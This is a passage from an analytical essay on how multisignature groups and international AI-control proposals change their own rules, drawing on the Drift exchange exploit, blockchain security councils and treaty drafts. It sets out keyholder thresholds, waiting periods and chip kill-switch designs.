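- On 27 March, Drift moved to a new council because a member was being replaced. The old signatures didn't count under the new configuration. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* (2026) notes that only one of the five signers carried over.
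- By 30 March, another durable nonce account had appeared, linked to a member of the new council. The attackers again had two signatures out of five.
- On 1 April, about a minute after Drift had made a routine test withdrawal, the attackers submitted two stored transactions. One created and approved a proposal to make them the administrator. The other added the second approval and carried it out. Control passed within seconds.

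The attackers had also created a nearly worthless token and traded it with themselves to give it a price of about $1. As administrators, they made Drift accept the token as security for loans, took over its price feed and lifted the limits on withdrawals. They deposited hundreds of millions of the tokens and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. Early estimates put the loss at $285 million, but Drift later counted about $295 million. As in the Bybit theft, the attackers didn't need to steal any signer's key.

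Drift paused the exchange at 18:31 UTC, nearly two and a half hours after the takeover. A one-day delay would have given the team about ten times as long to respond, but the team was reacting to money that was already disappearing. A proposal waiting in a queue is much easier to overlook, so somebody would have had to be checking for it. Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, had its own delay, which did hold up a little of the money. It held two of the attackers' transfers, worth about $5 million at prices on the day of the theft, until late July.

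### Whether the handover removed an earlier delay

Accounts differ on whether Drift had a waiting period before 27 March. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026) states that the move to the new council eliminated one. Choudhury agrees and describes the earlier delay as "typically 24 to 72 hours", which sounds like an industry norm rather than Drift's own setting. Neither source cites a record of the old setting.

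BlockSec and Four Pillars (2026), a research firm that traced the takeover on the blockchain, report only that the delay was zero at the time of the attack. Blockaid lists the zero delay as part of the new configuration without giving the old one, and Drift's recovery plans don't mention an earlier delay. It is therefore well established that there was no delay on 1 April, but not that the handover removed one.

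If the claim is true, one amendment removed the protection against all later ones. This could easily happen by accident when a group sets up a new multisignature instead of editing the old list, because someone has to copy every setting across. A charter could require the new configuration to keep the old delay unless the keyholders vote separately to shorten it.

### Making approvals expire

The change of council on 27 March set the attackers back by up to three days, because signatures for the old configuration were useless under the new one. Designers can build in this protection by including in every approval a fingerprint of the exact change, the version number of the current configuration and an expiry date. If five keyholders approve a proposal under version 12 and the group then replaces a member, the configuration becomes version 13 and the enforcement layer rejects all five approvals.

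The drawback is that every amendment cancels the approvals other proposals have collected. A keyholder who could create a new version just by changing a personal signing key could stall any proposal indefinitely. Routine key changes could instead void only the approvals made with the old key.

Time limits on signatures restrict how long an attacker can hold them before using them, but the limits have to be very short to stop an attack like this one. The attackers used the second set of signatures about two days after obtaining it, so a one-week limit wouldn't have helped. Solana's normal 90-second limit would have stopped them, but legitimate users want durable nonces because keyholders who keep their devices offline or live in different time zones can't all sign that quickly.

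Proposals, like signatures, can expire. OpenZeppelin (2024), a security firm that reviewed changes to the ZKsync network's governance, describes a rule under which proposals lapse if neither of two oversight bodies approves them by a deadline. The changes shortened that deadline from 90 days to 30. An AI charter could make approvals expire after several days and start a waiting period when the last approval arrives. BlockSec also recommends making approvals revocable, so that a signer who has second thoughts can withdraw approval without persuading anyone else.

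### Deception during a handover

The change of council may also have helped the attackers. BlockSec points out that signers are more likely to receive and approve administrative requests while a group is changing its members. Four of Drift's five signers were new, so they had little experience with the council's normal requests. This explanation is plausible, but the public accounts don't establish how the attackers obtained the second set of signatures.

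Frequent signing could dull people's attention in a similar way. In *Security Council Season 7 Retroactive Funding Request*, a request for more pay, hvax.eth reports that the council of Optimism, a blockchain network, completed 19 upgrade ceremonies in six months, compared with six in all of 2024.

Keyholders could bar all other amendments during a handover and for a few weeks afterwards, so that any request to change the rules in that period would be suspicious. They also need a way to check what they are signing. Under the rules Drift announced for its relaunch, signers must use dedicated devices and verify each transaction outside the main signing program. Drift also promised to disable durable nonces, delay critical administrative actions and send alerts about unusual proposals.

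### A group that can only cancel

A group can have the power to cancel changes without the power to make them. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which links readable names to blockchain addresses, has an eight-member council like this. People who hold ENS's tokens vote on proposals, and the council can cancel a malicious one before it takes effect. According to ENS DAO's *Security Council*, the council can't propose or amend anything. ENS created it because few token holders voted relative to the size of the treasury, and an attacker might have gathered enough votes to raid the treasury.

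Someone who captured such a council couldn't take the treasury or change the rules, but could block every attempt to fix the problem. ENS DAO acknowledges that this person could even cancel a proposal to remove the council. The council's power therefore expires after two years, when anyone can trigger its removal.

An expiring veto needs a renewal procedure, which can fail. In 2026, the founder of ENS blocked a renewal, and voters seated a successor council weeks later, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*. ENS let both councils cancel proposals during any overlap to avoid a gap. The successor needs five of eight votes to cancel, up from four. The higher threshold makes the veto harder for a faction to misuse but easier for an attacker to disable, because blocking a cancellation now takes four unavailable or bribed members instead of five.

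If an AI system has seven keyholders, letting a group of the same seven cancel amendments would add little protection against a conspiracy. If K is six, at most one keyholder opposed the amendment. An outside group, such as three of five scientific academies, could catch what the keyholders had missed or agreed to hide. The keyholders might also need a way to override the academies, perhaps by a unanimous vote after a second waiting period, because otherwise the academies could block every future amendment.

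### Which changes should wait

Amendments are seldom urgent, so they can usually wait longer than ordinary acts. For example, keyholders might renew chip licences without delay but hold amendments for 14 days. Decrypting weights into an ordinary file should also wait, even though it falls under the use rule, because a thief with a quorum for that act could steal the weights without an amendment.

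Whether a change raises or lowers a limit matters too. Drift's attackers raised the withdrawal limits for five assets by factors of 20 to 100,000 in a single transaction, according to Blockaid's figures. If Drift had let its administrator lower those limits immediately but delayed increases by two days, the attackers couldn't have emptied the exchange in 12 minutes, even after taking control. Four Pillars makes a similar point about the settings for how much customers could borrow against each token.

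ENS's *Voting Period Bulletin* (2026) records the approval of two one-way "break-glass" controllers, which can quickly disable a compromised part of the naming system without a full vote.

AI keyholders could apply the same rule to numerical limits. They could lower the largest permitted training run at once but wait 14 days to raise it. A machine can enforce this by comparing two numbers. It can't so easily tell whether a change to the keyholders or thresholds makes a system safer:

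- A higher threshold makes a system safer if it governs decrypting weights, but not if it governs shutting down a data centre.
- Expelling a keyholder might remove a spy or complete a capture.
- Raising K might protect the charter or entrench the faction that wrote it.

Making all of these wait is safer, with a narrow exception for stolen keys. A keyholder could suspend their own key immediately, but its replacement would wait for the full period. Nobody else would gain power from the suspension as long as the required number of votes stayed fixed. However, a thief with two of seven keys could suspend both, leaving five, which is too few to amend the charter if K is six. The true owners would therefore need a way to lift a suspension in person.

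If restrictions take effect immediately, a faction that could stop the chips at will might do so to damage a rival's industry or extract a concession. To limit this, a stop could end automatically after two weeks unless the keyholders confirmed it under the amendment rule. There would also need to be a gap before anyone could impose another stop. OpenZeppelin notes that the changes at ZKsync removed the cool-down period between emergency freezes. Without one, a council can impose a new freeze as soon as the last one ends.

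### The rules of security councils

Many blockchain networks have security councils that can change the network's software. Their rules show which thresholds and delays real groups have accepted.

| Network | Votes needed on the council | Ordinary delay | Emergency delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | About 18 days | None |
| Optimism | 10 of 13 | 14 days, planned in its charter | 14 days, planned in its charter |
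| Drift on 1 April 2026 | 2 of 5 | None | None |

The high thresholds partly reflect an outside standard. Base's *Security Council* explains that a network can reach "Stage 1", a rating of how decentralised it is, only if its council has at least eight participants and a quorum of at least 75%. The council must also include enough people from outside the main operator to block a decision. Base, which the exchange Coinbase runs, requires nine of 12 members to agree. Optimism's council could originally act with four of its 13 members. Optimism Foundation's *Protocol Upgrade #8* raised this to ten in 2024, which cut the number needed to block a decision from ten to four.

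*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires ordinary software changes to wait eight days on Arbitrum's own network, then through a challenge period of about a week, and then three more days on Ethereum, the larger blockchain on which Arbitrum depends. The first wait used to be three days. According to a proposal published by Goverland, an app for following governance votes, lengthening it would give the council more time to stop a malicious proposal and users more time to withdraw their money.

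Arbitrum applies the same wait when a council member changes a signing key. An attacker who tricked someone into changing a key would have to wait about 18 days for the new key to take effect. But a stolen key also remains valid for that long unless the council intervenes.

Optimism's planned rules are stricter about software changes but looser about changes to the Security Council's membership. Under its *Security Council Charter v0.1*, software changes would wait 14 days even in an emergency, and the Optimism Foundation could veto them during that time. Membership changes would not have to wait, so ten captured members could immediately replace the other three. Any software change by the new council would still be subject to the delay and the veto. The *Intro to Optimism's Security Council* places the 14-day delay in a later phase of the network's development.

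### When an emergency cannot wait

The main objection to waiting periods is that some repairs are urgent. If an attacker is already exploiting a flaw, 14 days is too long. Publishing the repair in advance can also reveal the flaw to attackers who didn't know about it.

Under Optimism's plan, the network could pause withdrawals immediately to protect users' money, while the repair went through the full delay. AI keyholders could likewise suspend chip licences at once but delay new firmware. This works when a stop is tolerable. Two weeks without the world's largest data centres would be extremely expensive, and hospitals or armed forces might depend on the models they run. The keyholders would then be under great pressure to install the repair immediately.

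Nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's council can make any change without delay if they face a "true security emergency", and they must publish a report afterwards. No program checks whether the emergency is real.

The council used this power in April 2026, after some of the cryptocurrency stolen from another service, KelpDAO, was moved to Arbitrum. According to the council's report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it froze about 30,766 ether. The council added a function that let it send a transaction in the thief's name, moved the money to an address that only a later governance decision could unlock, and then restored the original software. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* valued the money at more than $71 million and reported that law enforcement had provided information about the thief's identity.

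Most users who replied to the report approved of the result, and a slow vote would probably have allowed the money to be moved out of reach. One of them, Robby Greenfield, contrasted the freeze with the response at the lending service Aave, whose ordinary procedure had been too slow to adjust its risk settings during the same incident. But Greenfield and others objected that the council had no published criteria for using a power that could affect any account.

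Arbitrum's constitution gives a critical vulnerability in one of its networks as an example of an emergency. Here the thieves had robbed a separate service and Arbitrum's network was working normally, so the council had to interpret its power broadly to act. Because the case was sympathetic, it is an easy precedent to cite in a less sympathetic one.

Arbitrum has also removed one incentive to use the slower route. In an earlier design described on Goverland, immediate action required nine votes and delayed changes required seven, but both now require nine. Any nine council members can therefore choose either route, and only their own interpretation of "emergency" limits their use of the faster one. Token holders can vote to abolish the emergency power, but this typically takes at least 42 days, and the council could change the software many times before then.

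Pressure for speed can have the same effect elsewhere. Blockaid, which sells an automated service that checks and signs transactions, says that groups with high thresholds often struggle to reach enough signers, and then lower the threshold or add an emergency override. Such an override is also faster than the normal process when there is no emergency.

Several restrictions could keep an emergency route from becoming the normal one. The emergency route could require more votes than the slow route, although this raises the risk that too few keyholders will be available in a real crisis. Emergency changes could lapse after 30 days unless the keyholders confirmed them through the full procedure, so the emergency route alone could not make lasting amendments. The charter could also prohibit using the emergency route to change the keyholders, the thresholds or the delay itself. It should prohibit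 using the route to decrypt the weights as well, because nobody can undo that when the emergency power lapses.

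## Amendment rules in proposals for international control of AI

Writers who propose international control of AI usually explain who would approve an action but say much less about who could replace the approvers. Four proposals have enough detail to examine: a method for updating the rules in AI chips, a plan for a multinational AI project, a draft treaty against superintelligence, and a weekly licence for the world's AI data centres. Each is an early sketch by a few people, and no government has adopted any of them.

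### Rules that every approver must sign

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how states could jointly update the rules in the tamper-proof processor that would sit beside each AI chip. They call the keyholders "approvers" and expect them to be a few major states or groups of states. The factory would put each approver's public key into the processor during assembly.

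In the basic design, every approver must sign each new version of the rules. A version expires after a set period, such as three months, but a majority of approvers, such as three out of five, can extend it.

Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because a group of states could otherwise use the rules against a rival. For example, the group could throttle a type of chip that mainly one state uses, or threaten to do so until that state shared its technology. If every approver has a veto, new rules should pass only when all of them see a real danger.

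The alternative is a k of n vote, in which some states might have more votes than others and large companies might have a few. A state is then safe from the rest only if it can block a rule alone, which takes n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) If a rule needs seven of ten votes to pass, blocking it takes four, so at most two states can each have a veto. For three states to have one, the threshold must rise to eight and each needs three votes, which leaves one vote for the rest of the world. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on such a veto, and a voting system that satisfied them would work much like the system with approvers.

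They also give a reason to let a supermajority overrule a single state, namely that this state might be the one gathering too much power. States might accept the risk of being outvoted if they didn't know which of them it would happen to.

Requiring unanimity reduces safety because the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. If each approver independently has a 20% chance of opposing a new restriction, three approvers will adopt it 51% of the time and seven only 21%. Aarne and Petrie therefore want few approvers, and suggest that smaller states act together as one approver.

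### Expiry and the power to stop every chip

The rules expire so that chip owners can't keep using an old version. The processor has a clock, and the chip locks when its version of the rules expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, while bugs are still likely, and that later ones might last longer. If updates were optional, one state could quietly wait until the others had installed a new restriction and then be the only one able to break it.

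But expiry combined with unanimity would let any approver stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign the next version, or demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way to free its own chips could do more damage, because its refusal would disable everyone's chips except its own.

Extensions by majority are meant to prevent this, but they make another trick possible. After all the approvers sign a stricter version, some of them could secretly sign an extension of the old one and keep using it in a few of their data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists.

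The number of signatures that an extension requires determines how easy each abuse is:

| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who can secretly keep the old rules | Approvers who can stop every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With three approvers, a majority rule lets any two threaten to stop everyone's chips unless the third meets their demands. This would stop their own chips too, so the threat is most credible from states that have few chips or a secret way around the rules. Adding approvers makes both abuses harder, but it also makes new restrictions harder to agree on. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome the leverage such threats provide, since a group of states could use it to obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

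Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. The first is that chips could prove remotely which version they are running and block any return to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run the old rules on them in a hidden data centre. The second is to keep each approver's signing key inside a processor of the same kind, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions for the same period. That processor would have to resist tampering by the state that owned it, and Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

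### Limits on later rules

States might accept a weaker veto if no vote could change certain rules. One option is the fallback ruleset, the restrictive rules that a chip returns to when its current ruleset expires. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because small computations would always remain legal. An outvoted state could refuse the new rules and use the fallback, but it could then no longer do frontier research. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept this for long. They also consider the fallback too difficult to build into early versions of the processor.

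Another option is a rule that restricts future rules, such as a ban on any update that disadvantages a particular state. A processor can check that a number stays within a range, but nobody knows how to define unfairness precisely enough for a processor to detect it. For example, a limit on memory speed might look neutral but affect only one country's chips.

A ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter, is easier to build. Designers could create one by making updates optional, since owners would then install only the versions that gave them more freedom. This protects chip owners from the approvers. A waiting period that lets keyholders tighten a limit at once but makes them wait to loosen it works in the opposite direction, protecting everyone else from a dangerous use of the chips.

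Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet, which lets approvers loosen the rules but not tighten them, being used after a major AI incident, when governments agree that the danger is real but disagree about its extent. The first rules would ban all large computations, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. But if the original rules had a security flaw, the approvers couldn't force owners to install a repair. Better algorithms could also make computations below the original limit dangerous, and nobody could lower the limit.

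### Adding and removing approvers

Aarne and Petrie give no procedure for changing the approvers. If an update can rewrite the processor's list of approvers' public keys, all the current approvers must sign the update that adds a new approver. If the list is permanent, the new approver's key can go only into new chips, and the world would have two sets of chips with different approvers.

If updates can change the list of approvers and a sixth state wants to join the existing five, any of the five could refuse or demand something in return. A cautious approver would have good reason to refuse, since a newcomer more willing to take risks could veto every later restriction. But a state with its own chip factories could stay outside and make chips without the processor, so the five might need its membership more than it does.

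A bloc of small states could grow more easily. Suppose 30 of them generate one approver's key together, with a threshold of 20. They could reshare the key to admit a 31st member without asking the major states, because the chips would still use the same public key. A single state that already had a key could split it with a newcomer so that both had to take part in signing, but the newcomer couldn't check that the state had erased the original.

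Removing an approver is harder, because the approver would have to sign its own removal. The others could offer it something in return. They could also leave its key out of new AI chips, but those chips would take years to displace older hardware. Aarne and Petrie want each major bloc to have inspectors in the factories, and the excluded state's inspectors would probably notice that its key was missing.

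A removal rule agreed in advance might let the approvers remove one of their number if all the others agree. With five approvers, four could remove the fifth. Three could then remove one of the remaining four, and so on, until one of the last two removed the other. The rule would therefore need to set a minimum number of approvers who must remain.

A lost key would permanently block changes to the rules, even if all the approvers were on good terms. If one approver's government collapsed and its key disappeared, the other four could keep extending the current rules, so the chips would go on working, but nobody could patch a flaw in those rules.

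### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

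If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine founders (two-thirds) must agree before anyone can decrypt them. MacAskill proposes this to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has created AGI. The United States would need five other founders to decrypt the weights, and any six of the other eight could decrypt them without it.

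The allies would have much less power in the project's votes, which depend on equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that train no frontier models without permission and attack no member. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to new members, including companies, but only countries could vote.

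The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Under the draft treaty in the appendix, members need the project's approval for training outside the project that uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The project can change this limit, and the treaty doesn't list such changes among the major decisions, so as worded, the United States could raise or lower the limit by itself.

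For major decisions, the main text requires two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty lists its own amendment as a major decision but requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Since MacAskill presents the draft as a fuller version of the same plan, the missing condition may be an oversight. Without it, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone, depending on how the members count votes:

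| Equity that counts | US share | Enough to amend alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All equity, including shares without votes | 52 of 100, or 52% | No |
| Voting equity only, before any state buys part of the 23% | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| The same, after other states buy 2 of the 23 points | 52 of 79, or 65.8% | No |
| Voting equity only, if countries in good standing can't vote and no state has bought any of the 23% | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | Yes |

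The 67.5% figure depends on excluding non-voting shares from the total. The draft gives companies no voting rights but doesn't specify whether their shares still count in calculating two-thirds. The figure also depends on countries in good standing voting with their 10%, and it is unclear whether those that aren't members can vote.

If this reading is right, it matters who buys the equity. Other states would need to buy just over one percentage point to bring the United States below two-thirds. If companies bought the whole 23% first, none would be left for other states, and the United States would keep its 67.5%. American companies might do this for purely commercial reasons.

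The founders' shares of the key would limit what the United States could do with such a majority. It could vote to expel Germany or to give itself sole authority over the weights, but it would still need five other founders to decrypt them. Germany's share would also keep working until at least six founders reshared the key and at least four of the remaining eight erased their old shares.

But the shares protect only models that the project has already encrypted in this way. After amending the treaty, the United States could have the next model encrypted under its own key, and the older model would soon be out of date. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, and a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it. For this reason, the plan gives the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use them alone,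 a single member, such as New Zealand, could stop the project. The draft treaty mentions neither the kill switches nor the key shares, so it would not forbid the United States from removing them.

New members could join by buying equity and accepting the rules, and turning away a willing applicant would be a major decision. New members wouldn't receive a key share or count among the founders. China, which MacAskill hopes will join, could own up to 23% of the project without any say in decrypting its models. Sales of equity wouldn't reduce the American 52%. The draft has no procedure for expelling a member or article on leaving.

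### How the original Intelsat changed its rules

The original Intelsat required the United States to win allies' support for important decisions, however large its share of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that it would never have less than 50.5%, but for 14 kinds of important decision it needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Under a two-thirds rule, it would not have needed allies once its own share reached two-thirds.

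Even so, the rule could exclude particular allies. On a few matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could proceed without European support.

Intelsat also shows that a dominant member can give up power through a process agreed at the start. The 1964 agreements were temporary, and the United States agreed to renegotiate them in return for a quick deal. The new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and, after a transition, ended an American company's management of the system.

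MacAskill's draft copies this feature, with final arrangements due within five years of the creation of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. This timing makes it a weaker protection for allies than it was in Intelsat. A global satellite network needed ground stations in other countries, so the United States still depended on its partners. A country that had most of the world's AGI might no longer need its allies' money or talent, and could refuse to give up anything. The allies would have a stronger bargaining position if the renegotiation came before AGI.

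### A treaty that all parties can block, or that two can rewrite

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published two versions of a draft treaty with very different amendment rules. In the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the article *Treaty Revision Process* lets any party propose an amendment. A third of the parties must support considering it, and every party must accept it. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

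Under silent consent, states cannot block a change by doing nothing, but any state can still veto it. If this treaty had as many parties as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (191), and each had an independent 1% chance of rejecting an amendment, the amendment would have only about a 15% chance of passing.

Members would therefore be tempted to use the easier route in the same article, which lets the treaty's technical staff change definitions and methods with a majority vote of the Council. Changes to the purpose of an article or to voting procedures still require a full amendment, which protects the amendment rule itself. But much of what such a treaty prohibits depends on its definitions. If it defines an illegal training run as one above 10²⁴ operations, changing that number to 10²⁷ would permit runs a thousand times larger without amending the ban itself. Members who objected would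 have to argue that this changed the article's purpose, and the text doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

In MIRI's other version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees to them, and other parties may only recommend amendments. Two governments could therefore rewrite the obligations of all the others, although the commentary describes the rule as a high bar that requires substantial support from the parties.

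Scher and colleagues defend the small number by arguing that fewer parties can respond faster. They also expect that any agreement would need American and Chinese consent to work. Because the two states are rivals, each is a check on the other. But a third country would have little protection against a change that suited both, such as reserving the largest permitted training runs for Council members.

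This treaty uses a form of joint approval without cryptographic keys. Training runs above 10²² operations need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal, with special exceptions. The head of the technical body can change these thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either Council member can veto it.

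The Council decides by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could expel the other. It can add members, but each would presumably have a veto. The two countries would therefore have to choose, like the approvers of chip rules, between leaving a rising power outside and letting it block later changes.

Any party may leave with 12 months' notice. It must first give up or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After that, other parties may still use force against it if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop states from leaving to race to develop superintelligence, but they also strongly discourage a party from leaving because of an unwelcome amendment. The two Council members could also amend the withdrawal terms themselves.

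If China withdrew before any other country joined the Council, the United States would be the only member. Consensus would then require only one vote, so under the treaty's plain wording the United States could amend the treaty for all remaining parties. Requiring a minimum number of Council members would prevent this.

### Weekly signatures from three institutions

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025), the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a way to pause AI in an emergency. Each industrial AI chip would come with a trusted component that let it run only if three major international institutions had all signed an authorisation that week. At least one of the institutions would need to have no military ties. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became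 dangerous.

The signatures wouldn't name particular devices, so nobody could authorise one chip without authorising all of them. This limits what anyone could gain by capturing the institutions. A party that controlled all three institutions could keep every chip running, as they do today, but couldn't switch off a rival's chips while keeping its own running. Control of just one institution would let a party stop every chip, including its own.

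Aarne and Petrie describe the reverse arrangement for licences, in which a signature from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running. With three signers, all three would have to withhold their signatures to stop the chips, while under Buterin's arrangement one would be enough. Buterin's is better suited to a danger that only one institution recognises in time, and theirs is better if states might stop the chips to hurt a competitor.

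Buterin doesn't explain how to replace an institution, although a lost key would matter more in his proposal than in any of the others. If one institution lost its key or dissolved, nearly all industrial AI would stop within a week, just as one lost key made the cryptologists' election result unreadable.

No amendment threshold lets the three institutions replace one that has disappeared while protecting one that is deliberately pausing AI. If replacing an institution takes all three signatures, they can't replace one that has disappeared. If it takes two, any two can replace an institution that is deliberately pausing AI, so the requirement for three signatures no longer protects each institution's power to order a pause. A rule that removes an institution after several missed weeks has the same defect, because an institution orders a pause by refusing to sign.

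One fix would be to require any institution that wanted a pause to sign a message saying so every week. An institution that signed nothing would then probably have lost its key, and the other two could appoint a successor after a waiting period. A government could still forcibly prevent an institution from signing, so the waiting period would have to be long enough for others to notice. The chips would be idle during that time.

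The institutions' own rules also matter, because whoever appoints the heads of the three institutions could change what they sign without replacing any keys. A chip can check an institution's signature, but not whether the institution has acquired military ties or a new director loyal to one government.

The technology for such a switch has developed since Buterin wrote. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small security blocks spread through a chip, each of which would separately check for current authorisation and block essential operations without it. The switch would then be much harder to remove by tampering with one part. If the blocks stored the institutions' public keys permanently, replacing an institution would require replacing the chips.

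### The four proposals compared

The table uses MIRI's version with the two-member Council.

| | Aarne and Petrie | Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Scher and colleagues | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | A few major states or blocs | Nine founding states | No keys; American and Chinese inspectors approve | Three international institutions |
| Use rule | A majority extends the current chip rules | Six of nine founders decrypt weights | Both inspectors approve large training runs | All three sign every week |
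| Amendment rule | All approvers | Two-thirds of votes; main text adds six of nine founders | Consensus of the US and China | None |
| Admission | No procedure | Open to buyers of equity, without a key share | Council can expand, but no detailed procedure | No procedure |
| Removal of a keyholder | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |
| Exit | No procedure | No procedure | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters | No procedure |

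None of the proposals includes a way to remove a keyholder. Few states would sign a treaty that provided for their own expulsion. To remove a member, the others would probably negotiate a new treaty without it. Scher and colleagues point out that states have never amended the Outer Space Treaty and have negotiated new treaties instead. With AI chips, a new treaty wouldn't be enough, because the old keyholders would still control the chips already in use.

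Three of the four also have no exit rule, although a state can always stop cooperating. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to estimate when this would be tempting. They set the value of staying in the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let U be the value of winning an AI race, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. A state does better by staying if

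U × (1 − p) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should stay unless cheating first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the figure falls to about 56%. The result is sensitive to the value of winning, which nobody can measure. The model also treats conquest by a rival as no better than a catastrophe for everyone.

Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement enforced inside the chips might be less stable than one that relies on inspection alone. If inspectors catch a state cheating, its rivals can abandon the limits immediately, but if a state has bypassed the rules in its own chips, its rivals' chips still enforce them.

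A unanimous amendment rule would make this worse, because the cheating state could refuse to sign the update its rivals would need to lift their own limits. The agreement could let the other approvers act without a state that had broken the rules, but they would first have to settle who decides whether a state has broken them.
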